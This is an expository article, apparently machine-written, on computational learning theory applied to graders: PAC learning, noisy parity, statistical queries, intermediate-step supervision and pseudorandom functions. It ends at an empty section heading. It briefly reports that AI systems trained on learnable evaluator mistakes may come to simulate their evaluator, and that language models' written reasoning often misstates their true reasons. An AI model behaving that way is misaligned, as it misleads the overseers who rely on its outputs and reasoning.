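# Do human and model graders compute anything like the functions in cryptographic hardness proofs?

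## What it means for a grader's verdicts to be unlearnable

Computational learning theory is the branch of computer science that studies which rules a program can learn from examples, and how many examples and how much computation this takes. Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984) gave the field its basic definitions. It also argues that, if good ciphers exist, some functions are easy for a computer to evaluate but impossible for any efficient program to learn, however many examples it receives.

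Whether such functions occur outside cryptography is an open question, and grading is a natural place to look for them. A grader here is any person, model or program that maps a piece of work to a verdict or score, such as a teacher who passes or fails essays, a crowd worker who picks the better of two chatbot answers, or a test program that accepts or rejects code. An imitator is a model trained on a grader's past verdicts to predict its verdicts on new items. If a grader can be imitated, whoever relies on it can replace it cheaply. But an imitator can learn the grader's mistakes along with its standards, and Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that learnable mistakes in training turn an ideally capable AI system into a simulator of its evaluator.

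### The learning model

Treat the grader as a function f from a set of possible items to {0, 1}, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Each item has n features, present or absent: the essay has a thesis statement or lacks one, cites a source or does not. Items arrive according to some probability distribution D, such as the stream of essays that this year's students hand in. The imitator receives m labelled examples, that is, pairs (x, f(x)) in which each x is an independent draw from D. It then produces a hypothesis h, which is its own function from items to verdicts. The error of h is the chance that it gets a fresh item wrong:

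error(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)], for x drawn from D.

An algorithm is a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learner if, for any tolerances ε and δ, it produces a hypothesis with error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The tolerance ε allows for rare items missing from the sample, and δ allows for an unlucky sample. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, stresses that the algorithm must succeed for every f in a class of functions fixed beforehand and, in the standard version, under every distribution D. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ. The examples and the test come from the same D, so the guarantee for an imitator trained on student essays doesn't cover essays written to fool it.

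A checklist shows how the definition works. Suppose a teacher passes an essay exactly when it meets every condition on a private list, where each condition either requires or forbids a feature. Valiant's method for learning such a rule starts with a contradictory list that both requires and forbids each of the n features. It then removes every condition that any passed essay in the sample violates. It never removes a condition on the teacher's list, so the remaining list agrees with every verdict in the sample.

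Agreement with past verdicts would be worth little without a reason to expect agreement on new ones. The reason is a short calculation. A hypothesis with error above ε has at most a (1 − ε)^m chance of fitting m independent examples. If the imitator chooses among H hypotheses, the chance that any bad one fits the whole sample is at most H(1 − ε)^m, and this is below δ once

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln H + ln(1/δ)).

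Each feature on the checklist is required, forbidden or irrelevant, so n features allow 3^n possible checklists. With twenty features, about 500 graded essays are enough to find, with at least 95% probability, a checklist that disagrees with the grader on at most 5% of new essays.

Accuracy has to be compared with a baseline, however. If a lenient teacher passes 90% of the work, a program that always answers "pass" predicts the verdicts with 90% accuracy without learning anything. In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, Kearns and Valiant (1994) therefore measure error separately on the items that deserve a 1 and those that deserve a 0. Their weak learner must keep both errors below 1/2 by a margin of at least 1/p(n), for some polynomial p. This margin is the imitator's advantage over guessing. The program that always answers "pass" has no advantage,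 because it is wrong on every failing item. The strongest hardness results rule out even a small advantage. A small advantage would be useful because boosting can combine many slightly useful hypotheses into an accurate one, provided that the learner finds some advantage under every distribution.

### Examples and queries

An imitator with only an archive of past verdicts gets random examples, while one with access to the grader can also choose items to submit. Valiant separated these two sources from the start, as routines called EXAMPLES and ORACLE, and remarked that in a real system the oracle "may be a human expert". Later work calls a question to the oracle a membership query.

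An imitator that can query the grader can learn much faster than one that sees only random examples. If a grader's verdict depends on only ten features out of a thousand, combined in some arbitrary way, the imitator can start with one essay that passed and one that failed. It changes half of the features on which they differ in the first essay to match the second, and asks for a verdict. Either answer halves the set of features that could have flipped the verdict, so about ten queries isolate one feature that matters. Repeating the search under different settings of the features already found uncovers the rest. With k relevant features out of n, the time grows as a polynomial in n and 2^k. Servedio reports that, with random examples alone, no known method handles every such rule and every distribution faster than a brute-force search through sets of k features. For ten features in a thousand,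 there are about 2.6 × 10^23 such sets.

A claim that a grader is hard to imitate is incomplete unless it specifies which queries the imitator may make, and how many. A human examiner will grade a few dozen doctored essays at most, while a test program can answer millions of queries, limited only by the computing budget.

### Why an imitator may fail

Suppose a purchasing officer accepts a bid only if the bidder is on a private list of suppliers that follows no pattern, and each of 1,000 suppliers is equally likely to bid. An imitator with 200 past verdicts has information about at most 200 suppliers and must guess for the rest, so its expected error is at least 40%. This error comes from having too few examples, and after 5,000 verdicts the expected error is below 1%.

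The no-free-lunch theorem generalizes the case. As stated in the lecture slides *The No-Free-Lunch Theorem*, it holds that for any learner and any sample size m, there is a distribution and a perfectly consistent labelling for which the learner's error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. These numbers come from a case with 2m equally likely items whose verdicts are set by coin toss. The sample leaves at least half of the items unseen, and the learner gets half of those wrong on average, so its average error is at least 1/4. There must then be some fixed labelling for which its average error over samples is also at least 1/4. Since error cannot exceed 1, the error on that labelling must be above 1/8 for at least one sample in seven.

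More examples cannot remove the error caused by verdict noise, which is variation in a grader's verdicts on the same item. If a teacher follows a fixed checklist but, through tiredness or haste, gives the opposite verdict on a random 10% of readings, no imitator can get its error on the individual verdicts below 10%. The checklist itself can still be learned. Servedio describes an efficient method, due to Angluin and Laird, that learns checklist rules at any rate of random flips below one half, though it needs more resources as the rate approaches one half. An imitator that has learned the checklist disagrees with the teacher 10% of the time, whereas two readings by the teacher disagree with each other 18% of the time. A grader's inconsistency is therefore not evidence that its standards can't be imitated. A missing input has a similar effect. If the teacher reacts to handwriting and the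 imitator receives only typed text, some verdicts will seem random given the text, even though the teacher would repeat them on a second reading.

Computational hardness is a different kind of obstacle, and the standard examples come from ciphers. Suppose a clerk receives numbers enciphered with RSA, a public-key system. Anyone can encipher a number x by computing y = x^e mod N, where N and e are published. Deciphering y takes a private exponent, which the system's owner computed from the prime factors of N. The clerk deciphers each y and passes it if x is odd.

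These verdicts are repeatable, and the imitator can make examples without the clerk by choosing x, noting whether it is odd, and enciphering it. The rule is also short. With e fixed, an N of 2,048 bits leaves at most 2^2048 possible rules, and by the formula above about 28,500 examples are enough to identify one to within 5% error. But Kearns and Valiant, drawing on a theorem of Alexi and colleagues, point out that predicting the last binary digit of x appreciably better than a coin toss is as hard as recovering the whole of x, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that on an ordinary computer. They call such a learning problem "fair" because a short rule produces the labels. The purchasing officer's list is unfair in this sense because it has no description much shorter than itself.

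### What a hardness result covers

A hardness result proves that no efficient learner succeeds on every function in some class. Nearly all such proofs rest on an unproved assumption, and for rich classes this is unavoidable. If P = NP, meaning roughly that every puzzle whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, then an efficient program could find a rule that fits any sample of verdicts from any reasonable class. By the same calculation as for the checklist, that rule would predict accurately. So anyone who claims that a class of graders is computationally hard to imitate must assume at least that P ≠ NP, and usually something stronger about a particular cipher or puzzle.

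Some hardness proofs apply only when the imitator must state its rule in a particular form. Suppose a teacher passes an essay if it satisfies any one of three checklists. Finding three checklists that fit a sample is, in the worst case, as hard as coloring the points of a network with three colors so that no two linked points share a color, a problem for which computer scientists expect no efficient method. Predicting the teacher's verdicts is still easy, because the imitator can instead write the rule as a list of triples of conditions, where a passing essay meets at least one condition in each triple. With twenty features there are at most 64,000 triples, and the imitator can strike them out one by one, as it did with single conditions. Proofs that depend on the form of the rule therefore have little bearing on imitation, which requires only correct predictions. The relevant results are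 those Kearns and Valiant call representation-independent, which exclude every rule that a computer can evaluate efficiently, whatever its form.

Even these results concern classes of functions, and a single function is never hard to learn in the formal sense. For any fixed grader f, a trivial algorithm ignores the data and outputs f. This algorithm doesn't help someone who wants to imitate a real grader, because writing it down requires already knowing the grader's rule. The no-free-lunch theorem has the same structure, since a labelling that one learner fails on is easy for another. Ben-David (2024) concludes from the theorem that no learning is possible without prior knowledge, and Hirata (2025) has since formalized it in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*. "This grader is unlearnable" is therefore shorthand for saying that the grader belongs to a set of candidates that the imitator's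 builder cannot narrow down beforehand, and that no efficient method works across the set.

How much a result about a class of graders implies about one member depends on whether the proof concerns the worst member or the average one. Daniely proved a worst-case result, surveyed by Servedio, that applies to graders who add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold, except on a small fraction of items, say 1%, where they may depart from the sum in any way. Under an assumption about random systems of equations, no efficient learner is guaranteed to do appreciably better than guessing on every such grader. This does not imply that human examiners are unlearnable, because the proof needs only some awkward distribution of items and pattern of departures, and there is no reason to think that an examiner's lapses follow that pattern.

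Average-case results are stronger. With pseudorandom functions, where a secret key selects one function from a family, any given efficient imitator fails on nearly every key, even if it can query the function. But this guarantee assumes that the key is drawn at random, and no one picks a grader that way. The theorems also describe how difficulty grows with n, whereas a grader who attends to fifteen yes-or-no features has only 32,768 distinct items to judge, few enough to store every verdict in a table.

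A hardness result therefore implies nothing about a particular grader until someone connects that grader to the hard members of the class, either by resemblance or by embedding. Resemblance would mean that the verdicts of experts, crowd raters, language-model judges and test programs, on the items they ordinarily see, share the properties that make the cryptographic functions hard. Embedding would mean that a grader contains a hard computation that decides its verdict on some items, either by accident or because somebody put it there, even if the grader is easy to imitate on most items. Embedding is easier to achieve, but its effect depends on how often the hard computation decides the verdict. If it decides one verdict in a hundred, an imitator that tosses a coin on those items and is right on all the others has an error rate of half a percent.

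## Parity functions, with and without noise

Parities are the simplest functions that appear in hardness proofs, and they can be pictured as a grading rule. Suppose a teacher keeps a private list of flaws, such as a missing thesis statement or an unsourced quotation. She approves an essay if it contains an even number of the listed flaws and rejects it if the number is odd, so she rejects an essay with one flaw but approves an essay with two. Nobody grades like this, but the rule is as short as a checklist and as quick to apply.

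Write each essay as n bits x₁, …, xₙ, where xᵢ is 1 if flaw i is present, and let S be the set of flaws on the teacher's list. The verdict is the parity of the bits in S:

f_S(x) = Σ xᵢ mod 2, summed over i in S.

"Mod 2" means taking the remainder after division by 2, and a 1 now stands for a rejection. Each of the n flaws is either on the list or off it, so there are 2^n possible parities.

### Learning from clean labels

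Suppose there are four possible flaws and the teacher has graded four essays. Let sᵢ be 1 if flaw i is on her list and 0 otherwise. Every verdict then gives an equation.

| Flaws in the essay | Verdict | Equation (mod 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | rejected | s₁ + s₂ = 1 |
| 2 and 3 | rejected | s₂ + s₃ = 1 |
| 1, 3 and 4 | approved | s₁ + s₃ + s₄ = 0 |
| 2 and 4 | approved | s₂ + s₄ = 0 |

In this arithmetic 1 + 1 = 0, so anything that occurs twice in a sum disappears. Adding the top three equations cancels everything on the left except s₄ and gives s₄ = 0. The last equation then gives s₂ = 0. The top two give s₁ = 1 and s₃ = 1, so the list consists of flaws 1 and 3.

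Gaussian elimination does this systematically, in roughly n³ steps for n flaws. Servedio points out that it makes parities efficiently learnable under any distribution of items.

Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, and the number of examples needed follows from this. If two lists differ, some flaw is on one and not on the other. Each essay can be paired with the essay that differs from it only in that flaw. Switching between the two essays reverses the verdict of the parity whose list includes the flaw and leaves the other verdict unchanged, so the parities agree on exactly one essay in each pair. If essays are uniformly distributed, meaning that each flaw is present with probability one half independently of the others, a random essay rules out any given wrong list with probability one half. The chance that any wrong list fits all m graded essays is below 2^(n−m).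 With 100 flaws there are about 1.3 × 10^30 possible lists, yet 110 graded essays identify the right one with a probability above 99.9%.

### Learning from labels with mistakes

Now suppose the teacher gives the opposite verdict on a random 10% of essays. Learning a parity from such labels is the noisy parity problem, or learning parity with noise (LPN). Elimination fails on it because every addition of equations also adds up their mistakes. The sum of two labels is correct if both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. In general, if each label is wrong with probability η, the sum of s labels is correct with probability

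1/2 + (1/2)(1 − 2η)^s,

as Blum, Kalai and Wasserman prove in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*. With 100 flaws, elimination typically adds about fifty labels to work out whether one flaw is on the list, and at 10% noise that sum is correct 50.0007% of the time. With 1,000 flaws the advantage over a coin toss falls to about 2 × 10^−49.

With 100 flaws, a few hundred labels still contain enough information to identify the right list, because the right list mispredicts about 10% of the verdicts and a wrong list about half. The hard part is finding the right list without trying all 2^n possible lists.

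In one attack, the imitator picks 100 graded essays, solves the equations as if every verdict were correct, tests the resulting list on other essays, and repeats this with new batches until a list works. At 10% noise, a batch of 100 contains no mistakes with probability 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000, so an ordinary laptop would soon find the list. With 1,000 flaws, the chance is about one in 6 × 10^45. The running time grows roughly as (1 − η)^(−n), and *An Improved BKW Algorithm for LWE with Applications to Cryptography and Lattices* (2015) proves a bound of this kind for noise rates up to one quarter. Noisy parity is therefore hard only when there are many features. If a grader used a parity of a hundred features and erred one time in ten, an imitator who suspected this could still learn the parity.

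At higher noise rates, the best method is Blum and colleagues', which starts with far more examples so that it can add up far fewer labels. If there are 100 flaws, the imitator divides them into four blocks of 25, collects about 134 million graded essays, and sorts them by the last block. Adding two essays that match in that block produces a new example in which the block is zero. Repeating this for the third and second blocks leaves examples that involve only the first 25 flaws, each a sum of eight original essays. There is about a 63% chance that one of these examples contains only flaw 1. The sum of its eight labels then indicates whether flaw 1 is on the list, and at 10% noise it is correct 58% of the time. The imitator repeats the process with fresh essays, takes a majority vote, and does the same for the other flaws.

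With the best choice of block size, the running time is 2^O(n/log n), a small improvement on 2^n. Servedio reports that this is still the best result for any constant noise rate. *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* (2024) lists finding a faster algorithm, or proving that none exists, among the field's open problems. The method also needs about as many examples as steps, so an archive of a few thousand verdicts would be too small for it. When the number of examples is fixed and the noise rate is the hardest one for that number, the best attacks take exponential time, according to *Reduction from sparse LPN to LPN, Dual Attack 3.0* (2023).

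Even very little noise seems to make parities hard to learn as n grows. *On Learning Parities with Dependent Noise* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2024) notes that nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm when the noise rate is only about log²(n)/n. On the assumption that no such algorithm exists, cryptographers have built encryption, commitment schemes and hash functions, as well as identification schemes that a person can carry out without a computer.

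The assumption covers independent mistakes, but a human grader's mistakes may depend on one another. Suppose a teacher errs on exactly one essay in every pair. The sum of the two labels is then always wrong, so reversing it gives an equation without noise, and elimination works again. Golowich and colleagues prove that if ordinary noisy parity is hard, it remains hard when mistakes within small batches are weakly dependent. But for batches of two, their theorem requires each label to have between about a 47% and 53% chance of being wrong, whatever the other label is. A grader that inconsistent would be nearly useless, so the theorem gives little assurance about real graders.

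The difficulty also disappears if the imitator can submit its own essays. It can test whether flaw i is on the list by changing that flaw in any essay and comparing the two verdicts. At 10% noise, each comparison gives the right answer 82% of the time, and repeating it on a few dozen different essays makes the answer nearly certain. The hardness of noisy parity is therefore relevant only when the imitator cannot choose the items to be graded.

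### Short lists

If the imitator knows the list is short, it can try every possibility. Among 100 flaws there are 161,700 sets of three, which a computer can check against a sample almost instantly, but about 1.7 × 10^13 sets of ten. Cleverer methods need fewer steps. Chen (2024), in *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise*, reports that earlier algorithms for finding k relevant features out of n needed at least as many steps as there are sets of size k/2, which is about 75 million for ten flaws in a hundred. Chen's algorithm runs in time O(ηn/k)^k, where η is the noise rate, and is an improvement when η lies between k/n and the square root of k/n.

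No known algorithm runs in polynomial time if k grows with n, however slowly. But parities of two or three features are easy to learn, and these are the only ones that ordinary grading plausibly contains. For example, a rule that an essay must use British spelling in both the text and the notes, or in neither, is a parity of two features. If there are a hundred features, learning this rule means searching through 4,950 pairs.

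### Statistical queries

Noise makes elimination fail, but many other learning methods still work with noisy labels. In the 1990s Michael Kearns explained the difference by defining statistical-query learning, in which the learner never sees individual examples. It can request only averages, such as the fraction of essays that have flaw 3 and fail, and each answer is accurate to within some tolerance τ. Random label noise distorts these averages in a predictable way that the learner can correct, so anything efficiently learnable from statistical queries is also efficiently learnable from noisy labels. Kearns showed that most of the learning algorithms then known could work with statistical queries alone. He also proved, without any cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can learn parities from such queries.

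The reason is that knowing only some of the flaws in a parity doesn't help predict the teacher's verdicts. A checklist with one condition missing still predicts most verdicts, but a guess that includes 19 of the 20 flaws in a parity is right on exactly half of uniformly distributed essays, the same as a guess that includes none of them. An imitator that improves its guess step by step therefore gets no signal that it is getting closer.

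Other averages do not help either. Any query can be split into a part that ignores the verdict and a part that measures the correlation between some function of the essay and the verdict. Under uniform inputs, the squares of a bounded function's correlations with all 2^n parities add up to at most 1. At most 1/τ² parities can therefore shift the answer by more than the tolerance τ, and for every other parity the learner may receive the same uninformative reply. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents the lower bound in this form. With 100 flaws and a tolerance of 0.001, which takes about a million examples to achieve, one query can test at most a million of the 1.3 × 10^30 candidates, so a learner needs more than 10^24 queries. The argument gives no useful bound for lists of three flaws, because there are fewer than a million of them.

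The limit doesn't apply to elimination, because it uses the exact labels of individual examples. It doesn't apply to the block method either, because that method adds examples together before averaging. Blum and colleagues used the block method to show that parities depending only on the first log n · log log n bits, up to a constant factor, can be learned efficiently from noisy labels but not from statistical queries. These were the first functions shown to have this property.

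All of this depends on uniform inputs, and real flaws are rarely present in half of all essays. Suppose instead that each of 100 flaws appears in 5% of essays, independently, and that 20 of them are on the teacher's list. A guessed list that omits only one of the 20 now predicts the grade correctly 95% of the time, because that flaw is usually absent. Each listed flaw also now correlates with the grade, which it does not under uniform inputs. Among essays that contain a particular flaw, the teacher rejects about 57% if the flaw is on her list and about 44% if it is not. About 20,000 graded essays would be enough to work out, one flaw at a time, which of the 100 are on the list.

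### What gradient descent can and cannot find

Most imitators today are neural networks, usually trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the network's numerical weights in the direction that most reduces the average error. That direction is an average over examples, so it resembles the answer to a statistical query. On a long parity, the average is almost the same whatever the list is, so it gives gradient descent almost no information about the list.

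Kearns's theorem implies only that each algorithm fails on some parity. In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) proved a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer, trained with random perturbations added to each step. The result applies to the parity of any sufficiently large set S of features fixed in advance, including the set of all features. A network with |S| + 1 hidden units can compute this parity exactly, but unless the number of training steps is exponential in |S|, the trained network's correlation with the parity is almost always below e^(−|S|/18). For a parity of 20 features this bound would be 0.33, which rules out little, so the evidence on short parities has to come from experiments.

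In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to output the parity of a string of bits. When the final answer was the only training signal, accuracy reached 66% on eight-bit strings and stayed at 50% on longer ones. There are only 256 eight-bit strings, and training at such lengths ran for 6,000 steps of 256 examples each, so each string came up thousands of times. In a related task, the network had to predict a parity hidden in a sequence of 16 to 64 symbols, and accuracy was still between 46% and 51% after training was extended to 120,000 steps.

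Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, point out that the statistical-query bounds used to explain these failures assume adversarial or specially structured errors in the averages, whereas the errors in ordinary training come from random sampling. Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues have shown that ordinary training can learn parities, using a highly artificial network that in effect carries out Gaussian elimination. Barzilai and Shamir therefore prove a lower bound directly for standard training, showing that two-layer networks cannot learn certain periodic functions, which extend parity to continuous inputs, from polynomially many examples.

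Two cautions follow for grading. If a network fails to imitate a grader, another method may still imitate it easily, as Gaussian elimination does with a noiseless parity. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) also observes that any class of networks rich enough to compute parities contains targets that gradient descent cannot learn efficiently, even if most targets in the class are easy to learn.

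### Noise stability

Parities are also unusually sensitive to small changes in the item. Noise stability is the probability that a verdict stays the same when each input feature flips with a small probability δ. Verdict noise instead concerns repeated readings of an unchanged item, so a parity rule can give the same verdict on every reading and still have very low noise stability.

For a parity of k features, the verdict survives if an even number of the k features flip. This is the same calculation as for adding up faulty labels, so the probability is

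1/2 + (1/2)(1 − 2δ)^k.

With δ = 5% and k = 20, one feature flips on average, and the verdict stays the same about 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

By contrast, a majority vote over many features keeps its verdict about 86% of the time. The margins of the vote before and after the flips are approximately normally distributed, with a correlation of 1 − 2δ = 0.9. They correspond to two directions separated by an angle of arccos(0.9), or about 25.8 degrees. The verdict changes when a randomly placed dividing line falls between these directions, which has probability 25.8/180, or about 14%. Shoshani and Shamir use the same geometric formula in their proof.

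Suppose the teacher who approves essays with an even number of flaws has a colleague who approves essays with fewer than half the flaws on a long list. An assistant records the flaws for both teachers and gets each flaw wrong 5% of the time. If the first teacher's list has 20 flaws, the assistant's errors reverse about 44% of her verdicts, but only about 14% of her colleague's. Correcting a single listed flaw always reverses the first teacher's verdict, but it changes the colleague's only if the essay was borderline.

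High noise stability makes a grader learnable, at least for uniform inputs. With verdicts written as +1 and −1, every grading rule is a weighted sum of parities, and the squares of the weights add up to 1. The correlation between the verdicts before and after the flips is the sum of these squares, each multiplied by (1 − 2δ)^|S|, where S is the set of features in the parity. Large sets contribute almost nothing, so most of a stable rule's weight must be on small ones. The low-degree algorithm of Linial, Mansour and Nisan, which Servedio describes, estimates the weight of each small set by averaging over examples and predicts from the resulting sum. Its running time grows roughly as n^d for sets of up to d features, so it is practical only when d is small.

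Low noise stability is necessary for this kind of hardness but not sufficient. A parity of 20 features is very unstable, yet Gaussian elimination learns it easily from examples with noise-free labels. Some parities are also fairly stable. With three features and δ = 5%, a parity's output stays the same about 86% of the time, much like the majority vote's.

### Learning from intermediate steps

Gradient descent can easily learn a parity if the teacher shows her working. Suppose she goes through the flaws in order and, after each one, writes down whether the count so far is even or odd. If the relevant bits are 1, 0, 1, 1, she writes 1, 1, 0, 1. Each entry depends only on the previous entry and one new feature. If that feature is on the list, the entry is the parity of the two. Otherwise, it is the same as the previous entry. The imitator learns one simple rule at a time and can find each from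 averages over examples.

*Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026) uses a tree, another useful decomposition besides the running count. The tree combines features in pairs, then keeps combining the results in pairs, and reaches the parity of k features after about log₂ k rounds.

He and colleagues measured how much the intermediate results help. Transformers that learned to write out the running results before answering reached 100% accuracy at every length from 8 to 256 bits. When the researchers replaced the written results with uninformative text, accuracy fell to between 49% and 51%. In another version, the network wrote nothing, but training supplied the correct running result as a target at every position. Of 18 such networks, 15 reached at least 99.7% accuracy and the other three stayed at 50%. So a transformer can compute these parities without writing anything down, but it needed information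 about the steps during training, which answer-only training did not provide.

Theoretical results are similar. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that staged training on intermediate results teaches a transformer with log₂ k layers to compute the parity of k features, when k is proportional to n. Without intermediate supervision, iterative training with polynomially many samples and queries achieves no useful accuracy. For the parity of all the input bits, *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a favorable learning guarantee when the model is given the intermediate steps and a much weaker one when it is not.

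Seeing intermediate steps can also make functions other than parity easier to learn. Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, study a thinker that applies one fixed rule repeatedly, adding each output to the text it works from, until the final output is the answer. Even when the rule is just a weighted sum compared with a threshold, learning from final answers alone can be as hard as breaking a cryptographic assumption. With the intermediate outputs, the problem reduces to finding a rule that predicts each next output, which is easy for rules of this kind. A grader that explains every verdict step by step may therefore be easy to imitate even if its verdicts alone are not. This requires the written steps to be the ones that produce the verdict, and He and colleagues cite evidence that language models' written reasoning often does not give the true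 reasons for their answers.

Joshi and colleagues also show that the benefit can disappear when the steps come from more than one teacher. Suppose two teachers always reach the same correct verdict but reason differently, and a rule assigns each item to one of them. Each training explanation is labeled with its teacher, so the imitator can learn to reason like either teacher on the items that teacher explained. A new item has no such label to indicate which of the two learned models to use. If the assignment rule is hard to learn, then learning the verdict can be hard, under assumptions about lattice problems or pseudorandom generators. The imitator could still give two answers, one of which would nearly always be right.

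The proof uses a worst-case choice of teachers and assignment rule, and the difficulty goes away if the assignment rule is learnable. Real collections of worked solutions are mixed in the way the model describes. Joshi and colleagues give the example of MathInstruct, a training set in which some questions come with derivations in words and similar questions come with computer programs. They also prove that a small, well-filtered set of explanations from one teacher can be enough where a much larger unfiltered mixture is not. An imitator that can choose which teacher explains which item can efficiently reach any desired accuracy, and the number of explanations it needs from each teacher does not grow as the target error shrinks.

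## Pseudorandom functions and the small circuits that compute them

An imitator can easily learn a noisy parity if it can choose its own items. Pseudorandom functions are hard to learn even when the imitator chooses the items, and their hardness doesn't depend on noise.

Suppose an examiner holds a secret key s, a random string of n bits, and converts each n-bit item x into a verdict f_s(x) by a procedure that everyone knows. There is one rule for each of the 2^n keys. The definition of pseudorandomness uses a sealed box that returns a verdict on any item submitted to it. Half the time the box contains f_s for a random key. Otherwise it contains a truly random function, in which a separate coin toss fixes the verdict on each of the 2^n possible items. An observer who knows the procedure but not the key submits items and then guesses which kind of box it is. The observer's advantage is

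|Pr[guess "keyed", given a keyed box] − Pr[guess "keyed", given a random box]|.

The rules form a pseudorandom function family if, for every polynomial-time observer, this advantage shrinks faster than 1/p(n) for every polynomial p. The keyed rules are a tiny minority of all possible functions, only 256 out of 2^256 when keys and items are eight bits long.

Parities fail this test. The observer submits two items and then a third that contains exactly the flaws on which the first two differ. Under a parity rule, the third verdict is always the sum, mod 2, of the other two. Under a random function, this relation holds half the time, so it holds in ten such checks in a row only about once in a thousand attempts.

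Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali built the first pseudorandom functions in the 1980s. Their construction starts from a pseudorandom generator, a procedure that stretches a random n-bit string into 2n bits that no efficient observer can tell from random ones. The examiner applies the generator to the key and keeps the left half if the item's first bit is 0, or the right half if it is 1. She then applies the generator to that half, chooses again by the second bit, and so on. After n rounds, the first bit of the remaining string is the verdict. Servedio notes that pseudorandom functions exist if there are any one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

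### Turning a learner into a distinguisher

The proof that these functions are unlearnable goes back to Valiant. Suppose an efficient learner could predict the keyed verdicts with accuracy 1/2 + γ. An observer could then use it to tell the two boxes apart:

1. Run the learner, pass each of its queries to the box, and give it the box's verdicts.
2. Take the hypothesis h that the learner produces.
3. Draw fresh random items, submit them to the box, and count how often h agrees with the verdicts.
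4. Guess "keyed" if the agreement is above 1/2 + γ/2, and "random" otherwise.

If the box is random, its verdict on a fresh item is a coin toss independent of everything the learner saw, so h matches it half the time. The only exception is an item the learner happened to query, which has a chance of about 3 × 10^−30 per fresh item with 128-bit items and a billion queries. If the box is keyed, h matches its verdict with probability 1/2 + γ. When γ is one percentage point, testing h on 100,000 fresh items keeps the observer's chance of a wrong guess below 1% for either box. The observer could therefore tell the boxes apart, which contradicts the definition.

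A learner that worked for only one key in a thousand would still give the observer an advantage of about one in a thousand, which is also more than a pseudorandom function allows. So every efficient learner fails on all but a negligible fraction of the keys. The proof makes no assumption about how the learner works or what form its hypothesis takes. It also covers non-uniform inputs, because the observer can draw the fresh items from any distribution it can sample, provided that items rarely repeat.

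As with RSA, the obstacle is computation rather than lack of data. With a 128-bit key, about 1,800 examples are enough to identify the rule to within 5% error, but the obvious way to find it is to try all 2^128 keys.

A partial converse also holds. Oliveira and Santhanam (2016), in *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness*, proved that a typical class of small circuits either contains exponentially secure pseudorandom functions or has a nontrivial learner, but not both. A nontrivial learner may make queries, is tested on uniform inputs, and has to beat guessing only slightly, in somewhat less time than it would take to query almost every input. They also show how to convert any such learner into one that is highly accurate and runs in time 2^(n^ε), for any ε > 0. The equivalence allows a different program for each input length, and 2^(n^ε) can still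 be an impractical amount of time. But it means that, with query access, a typical class that contains no exponentially secure pseudorandom functions can be learned faster than by brute force.

### How small the circuits can be

A circuit is a network of gates that each compute one bit from other bits, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. The examiner's n rounds make a deep circuit. Since the 1980s, researchers have found hard functions in much shallower circuits. This matters because if hard functions existed only in deep circuits, they would have little to do with quick judgments.

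Kearns and Valiant started from the clerk who deciphers RSA messages. Deciphering means computing y^d mod N, where d is the secret exponent, and the usual method squares y repeatedly, which takes a deep circuit. Kearns and Valiant put the squares into the item, so the circuit doesn't have to compute them. For example, let N = 55 and d = 27, and let the encrypted message be y = 8. The item lists y, y², y⁴, y⁸ and y¹⁶ mod 55, which are 8, 9, 26, 16 and 36. Since 27 = 1 + 2 + 8 + 16, the clerk multiplies 8, 9, 16 and 36 and gets 2 mod 55, the original message. The clerk's secret is now which numbers on the list to multiply. The imitator learns nothing new from the longer item, because anyone can square y.

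A circuit whose depth grows only as log n can do this multiplication, and such circuits are equivalent to Boolean formulas of polynomial size. Formulas are therefore hard to learn from random examples if inverting RSA is hard. Kearns and Valiant extended the result to constant-depth circuits of majority gates, each of which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. They also extended it to finite automata, machines that read an item once from left to right and store only their current state, which is one of a limited number. The same results hold if the assumption is instead that factoring is hard, or that recognizing squares modulo N is hard. The drawback is that these results depend on inputs that are valid lists of successive squares. A random string of bits is almost never such a list, and no ordinary grader receives one.

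The security of an ordinary cipher also gives no protection against an opponent who can have messages of its choice deciphered, and an imitator with query access is such an opponent. *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, by Angluin and Michael Kharitonov, uses a stronger kind of cipher that withstands these attacks. Under the same three assumptions, formulas and constant-depth threshold circuits remain unpredictable even with queries. Single finite automata become predictable with queries, because Angluin had already found an efficient algorithm that learns them from membership queries and counterexamples to its current guess.

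Two further results still allow queries but do not need the strange inputs. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold built pseudorandom functions from majority circuits of depth five, which have five layers of gates that each output the majority vote of their inputs. Their result assumes that it is hard to factor Blum integers, the products of two primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. Kharitonov had earlier studied constant-depth circuits made only of AND, OR and NOT gates. The low-degree algorithm learns these under uniform inputs in time n^polylog(n), which is somewhat more than polynomial. Kharitonov showed that this is close to the best possible if factoring random Blum integers is hard even for programs given a certain amount of subexponential time.

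### Verdicts that depend on a few secret bits

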